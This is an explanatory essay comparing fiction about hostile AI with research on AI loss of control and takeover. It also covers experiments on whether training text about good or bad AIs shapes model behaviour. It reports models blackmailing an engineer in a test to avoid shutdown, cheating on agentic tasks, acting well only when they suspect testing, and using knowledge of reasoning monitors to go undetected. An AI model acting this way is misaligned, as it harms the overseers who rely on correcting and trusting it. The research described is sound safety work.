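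Christiano said nobody has a model or similar past events from which to calculate the risk. If people built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would expect "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real figure is much lower, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with a realistic government response. In September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A constant 4 per cent a year would add up to only 11.5 per cent over three years, so his estimates imply that the yearly risk rises.

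Paul Christiano's views have changed a lot. In a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked him when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, and he gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that by November 2026 Christiano thought there was about a one in three chance, if nobody slowed down, of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

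Some of the evidence behind this change comes from mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's view that AI made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and that machine learning could see a similar surge. He accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. He also points to a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI could do fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier and can now do around 40 per cent.

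The day after the lecture, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI will transform society, but they expect people and organisations to limit the pace more than the technology does. A hospital that buys a highly capable model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, so that safety doesn't depend on alignment alone.

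Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had been more sceptical the year before. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades and considered the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They deliberately gave no probabilities, but tried to make predictions that could show whether they were wrong. The newer essay treats the possibility of AI improving itself as a question that needs evidence.

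Their argument is strong for schools, hospitals and most companies, and a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is weaker against Christiano's fear, because the process he worries about could start inside an AI company, which writes its own rules and can adopt its newest model in a day. METR's report describes this happening at Anthropic, where employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

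A takeover also has to succeed outside the company, where slow institutions could help prevent it. The AI in *AI 2027* has to wait until 2030 for enough robots, and if factories took twenty years to build them, people would have much longer to notice and respond. But those institutions may also be slow to react, and Christiano thinks AI could also gain power through hacking and persuasion. If people willingly worked for an AI, it wouldn't have to wait for factories to build robots.

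The next three years may not settle the disagreement. If they pass without a takeover, a forecast of a 1 per cent chance will have done better than a forecast of 15 per cent, but only by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.85, or about 1.16 to 1. The forecast that AI will be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 is a much quicker test of how fast AI is progressing, though it won't show what goals such an AI would have.

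## How the fiction differs from research on loss of control

*AI 2027* is a story, but it differs in several ways from most novels about dangerous machines. The table compares typical fiction with typical research on loss of control. *AI 2027* and the tales of Clippy and Sable count as research here because they are meant to illustrate arguments about real AI.

| Feature | Fiction | Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
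| Machine's motive | Revenge, self-defence or an order taken too literally | A goal unrelated to people, or no motive at all if people lose influence gradually |
| Warning signs | Somebody notices them, and others ignore them | AI systems may hide them, or rising prosperity may disguise them |
| Speed | A microsecond to several generations | Weeks to decades |
| Length of the struggle | Often years | Very short, or no open struggle |
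| Chance of human victory | Real, especially in films | Very low once machines are far more capable |
| Number of AI systems | Usually one | One, a few rivals or millions |
| Human institutions | In the background, while a few characters decide everything | Companies, governments and markets drive events |
| Likelihood | Not stated | Sometimes a number, often only a word such as "substantial" |

Fiction and research differ least on speed. In fiction, Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond, while Forster's underground society declines over generations. Researchers disagree almost as widely about how quickly humans could lose control.

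### Hatred is rarer in fiction than its critics suggest

Researchers often begin by rejecting the idea of a machine that hates people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) opens with a section that calls "Will AI Hate Humanity?" the wrong question. The idea still appears in public argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, found four speakers who predicted a hostile uprising like that of Skynet or Frankenstein's monster.

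In *The Terminator*, Skynet kills to survive, and the pseudonymous blogger skluug uses this to defend comparing the film to real AI risk. In both cases, the worry is that people will build something more powerful than themselves that doesn't share their goals.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model list the reasons for bad decisions by fictional machines in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common reason was misread instructions, at 14.8 per cent, just ahead of decisions to harm some people for a greater good. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent and strategic advantage for 0.3 per cent. Hatred was not in the top ten. These figures are rough because the model worked from memory, not from the texts. For example, it listed preserving life on the planet as Skynet's reason for launching its missiles.

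If the count is even roughly right, the typical fictional machine is more like Williamson's humanoids than Ellison's AM. In that case, research differs from fiction mainly in how it treats self-preservation and power. Few fictional machines go wrong by seeking either, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom expect almost any goal to lead a capable machine to seek both.

Sermanet and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant, so the paperclip story is unlikely. In their tests, a modern model given written rules agreed with human raters on 95.8 per cent of answers, while the fictional machines' own decisions agreed only 21.2 per cent of the time. This is good evidence against a powerful machine that misreads simple instructions, but it doesn't count against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because a machine can understand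 a goal without adopting it.

### Why the war disappears

A long war gives a film its plot, and as skluug puts it, there would be no movie if humans didn't stand a chance. In *The Terminator*, the human resistance has practically won by the time Skynet sends an assassin into the past. The Blight and Colossus also lose, though people beat them only with alien help. Čapek's and Ellison's human characters lose, so the hopeful ending is more typical of films than of fiction as a whole.

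Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable has no war, because nobody knows there is an enemy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Someone who accepts this definition has little use for a resistance movement and has to focus on prevention.

Fiction also tends to supply a warning, because readers need clues. Kuno tells his mother that the Machine is failing, and Susan Calvin works out what the Machines' small errors mean. Researchers, by contrast, worry about a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people might never detect the most severe incidents, or trace their cause.

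A novelist can manage only so many characters, which may be why AM absorbs its rivals and Colossus joins forces with its counterpart. Researchers don't have this limit, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that involves millions of systems and the institutions that adopt them, with no main character. *Accelerando* comes closest to this in fiction, since its companies are more important than most of its people.

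The fiction and the research agree most on how loss of control begins. Uuk and colleagues use a distinction from the *International AI Safety Report* between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss, people hand over decisions because they trust the machines or fear falling behind, until nobody can effectively oversee the machines. In active loss, the machines work against oversight. The stories of Skynet and Colossus include both, since governments afraid of an enemy give them control of weapons before either machine resists. The same fear leads the committee in *AI 2027* to keep Agent-4 running.

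### What fiction had first

In 1909, more than a century before *Gradual Disempowerment*, Forster described people losing control to a system with no wishes of its own. Williamson wrote in 1947 about humanoids that followed a well-meant instruction too literally. In 1950, 58 years before Omohundro's paper on AI drives, Asimov wrote about Machines that protected themselves for humanity's sake.

Some writers outside fiction also discussed loss of control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. He compared them to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, written for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) traced the fear of computers to the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein and science-fiction magazines. Good was right when he complained a year later that people seldom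 discussed control outside science fiction, though Wiener had done so. Good added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

Research has added reasons to worry about loss of control that don't depend on a particular plot. Asimov's story is about one set of machines with one goal, while Omohundro's argument also applies to a chess robot. Researchers have also produced results that appear in none of the novels described here, such as the estimate that sparing the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, or the finding that training on insecure code can make a model talk like a villain.

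Research on loss of control also lacks direct evidence, because nobody has observed an AI takeover. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. They asked whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would hold up outside the laboratory. No study scored highly on the last of these. They call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome.

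Their evidence covers models up to mid-2025 and is already dated. For example, they found that it leaned slightly against models being aware of their own situation, which is harder to believe now that newer models' output includes suspicions of being tested. Better studies may not fully close the gap in evidence, because a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities would itself be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) raises the same difficulty and concludes that researchers will have to rely partly on theory.

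The research is vague about how likely these outcomes are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that leading experts see the risk of takeover as "substantial", while *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds no agreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. A novelist does not have to estimate the likelihood, but when researchers give no number, readers usually have to estimate it themselves.

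### Fictional evidence and good stories

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky explained a common mistake: people treat a film as a historical case, as if its events had happened on some other planet, even though they rarely believe it is a prophecy. He had named the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*. He also caught himself making it when someone cited a character from *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence about brain implants. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before realising that neither the character nor the hardware existed.

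His main argument is that a story cannot leave its facts as probabilities. A character may not know what is true, but the writer has to decide. People then refer to all those decisions by a single title, such as *The Matrix*, and ask whether the future will be like that.

Yudkowsky puts this in terms of bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds that a claim is true. Suppose a plot is so specific that its odds start at about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence, they are

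$$2^{-100}\times 2^{98}=\frac{1}{4}$$

or one to four, a probability of 20 per cent. Ten more bits would raise that to 99.6 per cent. Nearly all the work goes into making the claim worth discussing in the first place, and someone who starts from a film has skipped it.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a related problem called good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate how likely dramatic futures are and underestimate how likely dull ones are. Bostrom suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and nobody to replace it. This might be more likely than an invasion that heroes defeat, but it would be less entertaining to watch.

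Correcting for the bias that stories introduce moves probability from robot wars towards quieter disasters. This may not lower the overall probability of disaster, and Bostrom thinks it might raise it. For example, someone might assign a probability of 4 per cent each to a robot war and a quiet extinction. If stories have doubled the first figure and halved the second, the corrected figures are 2 and 8 per cent, and the total rises from 8 to 10 per cent. If the person had started with 8 and 2 per cent, the same correction would have lowered the total from 10 to 8 per cent. People who dismiss AI risk because it sounds like *The Terminator* lower their estimate for robot wars but don't raise their estimate for quieter disasters. Researchers' own scenarios, including *AI 2027*, also need correcting for this bias.

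### Fiction as a thought experiment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied to Yudkowsky in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010) that a story can provide insight even when it provides hardly any evidence. Fiction would have nothing to offer a perfect reasoner, who would already have considered every possibility, but people overlook some. Someone who has never thought of a possibility in effect gives it a probability of zero, and under the ordinary rules of probability no amount of evidence can raise that probability. A story can correct this by bringing the possibility to mind.

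One reader answered that in a sane world, serious analysts would do this job by asking what could happen, whereas a writer looks for a barely plausible setting that would make an entertaining story. The reader saw this as the difference between the paperclip maximiser and *The Terminator*. Relying on analysis is a fair ideal, but Forster's earlier story suggests that analysts can take a long time to reach a possibility that a storyteller has already described.

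In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) offers a way to use both fiction and research. He draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people arrive at a hypothesis and how they justify it, and uses fiction only to arrive at hypotheses. A novel may suggest something that general intelligence requires, but he keeps the suggestion only if at least two independent fields support it.

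That may be slightly too strict, because a thought experiment can sometimes refute a claim by itself. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fell faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair should also fall faster because it is heavier than either stone. Similarly, anyone who thinks that a machine with good aims would necessarily accept correction has to explain why Asimov's Machines are impossible. A coherent story can refute a claim that something must happen or never could, but it can't show that something is probable. The story's coherence also needs checking, since good writers can make time travel seem coherent too.

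A reader can check whether a claim misuses a story by restating the claim without the story and seeing what still supports it.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who hears about building a very smart AI and asks, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" This misuses the film, because the speaker offers no other reason to believe that building a very smart AI leads to nuclear war. Omohundro's argument about self-preservation does support a narrower claim, that a machine in charge of weapons might use them on people who tried to switch it off. In that case, the film is only a quick way to explain the claim.

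I. J. Good made legitimate use of fiction when he mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He treated this as a possible objection to the intelligence explosion, and answered that the machine could improve itself gradually instead. The story also raises a real question about whether a machine with its own goals would build a successor that might not share them. The answer affects how fast an intelligence explosion could go, and experiments on whether models protect their goals are relevant to this question.

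The same test applies to Sable, which passes because it illustrates a separate argument. A reader who became more worried because Sable escaped so cleverly would be generalising from fictional evidence.

A plausible story can still mislead by directing attention to the wrong questions. People who start from a story about a robot war tend to ask who would win, and may never ask how anyone could tell what a model's goals are.

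### Is the research a religion in disguise?

Some critics go further and regard the whole subject as a religious story in technical language. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers feel out of place in the present world. They expect a perfect one to replace it soon and hope to live there in purified bodies, or in these books, as uploaded minds.

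Stross, whose *Accelerando* helped to popularise these ideas, now thinks that self-described rationalists are rebuilding the Christianity they grew up around ("It's all just a re-implementation of Christianity"). Another commenter asked what a sensible attempt to prepare for the future would look like if it didn't feel like Christianity. Stross didn't suggest a better method. He answered that he was a sceptic and described a novel he is writing, in which such beliefs become evangelical religions and cause holy wars.

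The promised paradise resembles a religious apocalypse much more closely than the feared disaster does, because a paperclip maximiser doesn't judge or save anyone. Research on loss of control does share some features with an apocalypse, including an end that may be near, a small group who see it coming, and a choice in the present that determines everything afterwards.

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, also mainly criticize the promises. They ask why so many technology leaders admire Banks's Culture novels, when Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich. Elon Musk's family office is called Excession, after one of the books, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Boucher and McAvan think the leaders miss the irony. Banks described the Culture's humans as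 "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and the Culture's secret service does terrible things for a good cause. Readers who miss the irony can use the novels to excuse upheaval as a step towards abundance.

The admiration for science fiction is well documented, but its effect is not. Boucher and McAvan accept that science fiction hasn't strictly determined what its admirers do, but say it gives them ready-made justifications. They also call superintelligence a "science-fictional guess" and mock it as a "digital Jesus". Part of their case was that language models still struggled with complex reasoning, but this year's advances in mathematics have made that claim out of date.

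Amodei uses fiction as evidence in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He mentions Banks's *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture beats a cruel empire at its own game, and he treats the Culture's values as a winning strategy. The novel is harmless as an illustration of that idea, but it isn't evidence for it, because Banks decided who won. The Culture's machines also trick the player into the contest.

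The usual reply to all these critics is that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a very dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of bringing Genesis into cosmology. Later measurements supported his proposal. If people raised on stories of apocalypse would expect one whether or not it was coming, then their expecting one is no evidence either way. That removes one reason for belief, but it doesn't change the strength of the arguments and experiments.

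Despite this reply, the charge still holds in part. It gives good reason to discount confidence that people have picked up from those around them, including some of the high estimates that insiders publish. It should also make readers suspicious of writers who describe only paradise and extinction, because a religious pattern would leave out the untidy outcomes in between.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present problems and helps to justify leaving AGI in the hands of a few. This criticism fits a company that says it must build superintelligence first because superintelligence could kill everyone, but it fits poorly with people who want nobody to build it.

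The remaining worry is that these forecasts resemble failed prophecies, which believers reinterpret when they don't come true. The American preacher William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he didn't, some decided that the event had taken place in heaven. *AI 2027* has been more responsive to evidence, with its team grading its predictions and moving its dates both earlier and later. But dates can move indefinitely, so tests of how models behave in unfamiliar settings would answer the worry better, because their results could count against the claim about dangerous goals.

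## What stories about hostile AI do to people and to AI systems

Stories about hostile AI could affect the future even if they are poor evidence about it. They might make people more afraid of AI or give engineers ideas about what to build. They might also teach language models, which learn from text, how an AI is supposed to behave. This last effect has the best experimental support.

### Do films make people afraid of AI?

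*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 British adults about eight ideas of what AI might do. The table shows five of these ideas.

| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
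| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |

The researchers call the idea of more powerful computers "uprising", but they did not mention a revolt in the wording they gave people. Someone who feared a kindly ruler like Asimov's Machines could have expressed the same concern, so the 45 per cent may not all fear a hostile AI like Skynet. Slightly more people worried about losing jobs and human company.

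When 622 respondents explained AI as they would to a friend, only 14 mentioned a film, a series or fiction in general, and only two named *The Terminator*. A quarter mentioned robots, though, and people can get an image from films without remembering where it came from. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* cited *The Terminator* more often than any other work as an influence on the public, but this is informed opinion rather than a measurement of its influence.

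Experiments are better evidence, but most have not tested the effects of stories about hostile AI. In one, psychologists showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed a control group a different film. The robot film gave viewers a clearer understanding of humanoids, and people with a clearer understanding tended to associate such robots more closely with themselves. If anything, the film made robots seem less alien. The experiment provides little evidence of how a film about a murderous machine would affect viewers, or how long any effect would last.

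Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" to attract attention, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about their research. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that support for the campaign was the same whether a survey used that phrase or the neutral "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that the campaigners are channelling a fear people already have. Her finding is good evidence that the label has little effect, but films could still have contributed to the fear.

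### What the polls of 2026 can't show

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A week later, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. Sixty-four per cent, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

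Wording affects such results, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that worded the question differently. All five recruited people at random, unlike polls that anyone can join. When a survey offered a middle answer, many people chose it, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In one survey, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good.

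None of this shows that fiction caused the worry, because the polls didn't record what people had watched. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of several films about AI. Suppose that figure still holds. If everyone in that group is concerned about human survival, then 54 of the other 81 people in every hundred, or about 67 per cent of film-watchers, must be concerned to make up the 73 per cent. If nobody in the group is concerned, it is 73 of the 81, or 90 per cent. The polls are therefore consistent with the films having lowered concern by 33 percentage points, raised it by 90, or had no effect.

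Surveys have found that how much science fiction people watch predicts their attitudes to AI and robots, but this does not show that watching it shaped those attitudes. People choose what to watch, and someone already uneasy about machines may choose differently. Images from the best-known films also reach people who have never seen them, through jokes and news photographs, so there may be no unexposed group to compare with.

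The timing of Americans' growing concern about AI fits other causes better than it fits films about hostile AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. *The Terminator* had come out 37 years before that period began, whereas AI itself and what people heard about it changed during it. Job loss was already a leading reason for concern in 2021, and 71 per cent of adults now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac's September poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. Its respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing so by themselves (33 per cent), which would be surprising if robot films were the main source of fear.

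Fiction could still affect how people understand the news. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), said his first concern was his job and described self-driving trucks running day and night. Then he brought up *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that." His worry has an economic cause, and he uses the film to talk about it. Fiction seems most likely to influence public opinion in this way, but the evidence that it has made people more worried overall is weak.

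### Warnings that people read as plans

Fiction's influence on the people who build technology is much easier to document, because they announce it. Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in Banks's Culture novels, and in 2018 he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. He also used Banks's term "neural lace" for brain implants, which his company Neuralink now makes. Boucher and McAvan's 2026 essay also cites the name of Musk's family office and Hassabis's praise for the series. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI presented a new talking assistant, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with his operating system.

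These admirers often like books and films that were at least partly warnings. Facebook renamed itself Meta after the metaverse, a virtual world in Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), a novel in which much of the United States has broken up into territories run by companies. Days later, in November 2021, the writer Alex Blechman posted a joke in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. Stross used the joke in the title of a 2023 talk, where he complained that billionaires were trying to build the science fiction they had read when young.

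The complaint is partly true, but a borrowed name is poor evidence that anyone built anything differently. The name of a SpaceX landing ship doesn't affect how boosters land on it, and researchers had put implants in human brains years before Neuralink existed. To show that a novel mattered, one would need to find a decision that its reader would have made differently without it.

The physicist Leo Szilard provides one of the few clear cases of a novel giving someone a reason for a particular act. In 1932 he read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes cities destroyed by atomic bombs, and the following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The novel may or may not have helped him with the physics, but he later explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells, and that he therefore didn't want his patent to become public. He assigned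 it to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret.

The film *WarGames* (1983) had a similar effect. In it, a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by playing what he thinks is a game with a military computer. President Reagan watched it and asked his most senior general whether this could really happen. The general replied that the problem was worse than Reagan thought, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. In both cases, someone took the story as a warning. Two famous cases can't show how often that happens, but they are better documented than any case of a company building an AI system because a novelist had warned against it.

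The nearest thing to a Torment Nexus in AI came from nonfiction. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If that is right, Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, helped start two of the companies trying to build it. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, though. A technology this valuable would probably have attracted companies anyway, so the warnings may have affected who started first more than whether anybody did.

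### Can a model learn to play the villain?

Language models learn from text that includes a great deal about AI, and they can't decide to treat a story as only a story, as a reader can. The hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment* is that a model trained on text about dangerous AI learns to predict that AIs will be dangerous, and then acts as it predicts an AI would. Gwern's story about a model that has read about Clippy and wonders whether it is Clippy is a fictional version of this idea.

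An example with invented numbers shows why a model might behave well in ordinary use and badly in a strange situation. Suppose that 1 per cent of the AIs a model has read about are villains in thrillers. An AI that discovers its engineer's love affair just before he shuts it down is a very unusual scene, and suppose it is 99 times as likely in a thriller as anywhere else. The odds that the model is continuing a thriller are then

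$$\frac{1}{99}\times 99 = 1$$

or one to one. A villain that accounted for 1 per cent of the text now has a 50 per cent chance of being the character the model imitates.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and learned from about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One model got ordinary web text. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with unflattering accounts of fictional machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more got the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced a tempting choice and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

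The team then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action. In one scenario, which the researchers derived from Agent-4's plans in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions below, but the team wrote none for the textbook questions.

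| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions like the added documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples raised the rate by only six points, from 45 to 51 per cent, and made no difference on the textbook questions. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so both figures could come from models with hardly any overall preference. The evidence here is therefore much stronger that good examples teach good behaviour than that bad examples teach bad behaviour, though the improvement after filtering suggests that ordinary text about AI does some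 harm.

The differences partly survived further training as an assistant. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra accounts of bad AIs also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has a clear concept of it.

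The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the added documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction and film plots, and the filter also removed factual writing about AI. The team had the resources for only one run of each version. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting over several hours with access to email. The good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

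### Stories in which the AI behaves well

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The team concluded that the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, hadn't covered situations where they acted on their own. The models therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which would make sense if its good behaviour were partly tied to a character called Claude.

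The team trained experimental models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. It also used about 12,000 machine-written stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator explains its thinking. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none dealt specifically with blackmail. Training on both the documents and the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding the stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3 compared with the documents alone. In a version of the experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later training by trial and reward.

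The team collected about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in dilemmas very like those in the tests, but training on them lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, but the models did no better on a separate, broader set of audits. Models trained on a much smaller dataset, in which a person faces the dilemma and an AI gives advice, did as well on the original tests and better on the audits.

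Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its bad expectations from science fiction. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing science fiction from the training data. Good stories could improve a model whose faults came from somewhere else, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. The team also isn't sure which feature of the stories matters. They tried to portray an AI with something like good mental health, able to set boundaries and stay calm, but any stories about kind AIs might have worked equally well.

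### Where the effect fades

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, but left out safety training because it might have hidden any difference between them.

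On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests that used realistic conversations, the model trained on text about bad AIs behaved about as well as the one trained on text about good AIs. It behaved better on one test and worse on another, which was about blackmail. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither, so training on text about AI may matter more than whether the AIs in it are good or bad. When the models worked as agents, on tasks such as programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average results did not differ significantly.

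This is the strongest evidence against expecting much from the method, although it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. The stories in *Teaching Claude Why* described a whole character and its reasons, while Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe choices in particular scenarios. Anthropic also later trained its models to be that character, whereas OpenAI deliberately left such training out. Stories about a good AI may need to be followed by training that teaches the model that they are about itself.

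Anthropic's researchers consider the problem unsolved. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Strong evidence shows that training text can change what a model does in tests, but the evidence is mixed on whether it changes what a capable model does when it works for hours on a real task. No experiment has yet separated the effect of novels from that of everything else written about AI.

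### Should AI companies leave the villains out?

Stories about dangerous AI might make AI dangerous, so developers could remove them from training data. Tice and colleagues' filtered model behaved better than the ordinary one, improving by 14 points, but the filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the documents in the main training data. Adding 1 per cent of examples of AI behaving well produced a 36-point improvement. Doing both worked about as well as adding the good examples alone, which suggests that the stories about dangerous AI did little measurable harm once the model had also learned from good examples.

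A model that has never read about a deceptive AI may also be worse at recognising deception, in itself or in another system. In many of the good examples, the AI considers a bad action before rejecting it, which would be hard to write without describing the action. A model kept ignorant of the whole subject would also be little help with AI safety research.

The evidence doesn't give writers much reason to stop writing about hostile AI. Writing more stories about well-behaved AI is more promising, and some people have begun. A group called Hyperstition supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of such stories for some of their experiments. A model learns from these stories even if readers find most of them dull because a machine that accepts correction creates little conflict.

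The case for filtering is stronger for technical writing than for fiction. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when somebody is watching. HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors gives a model a bad example, but a description of the monitoring system could show it how to follow that example undetected. Adding uplifting stories would not remove that information.
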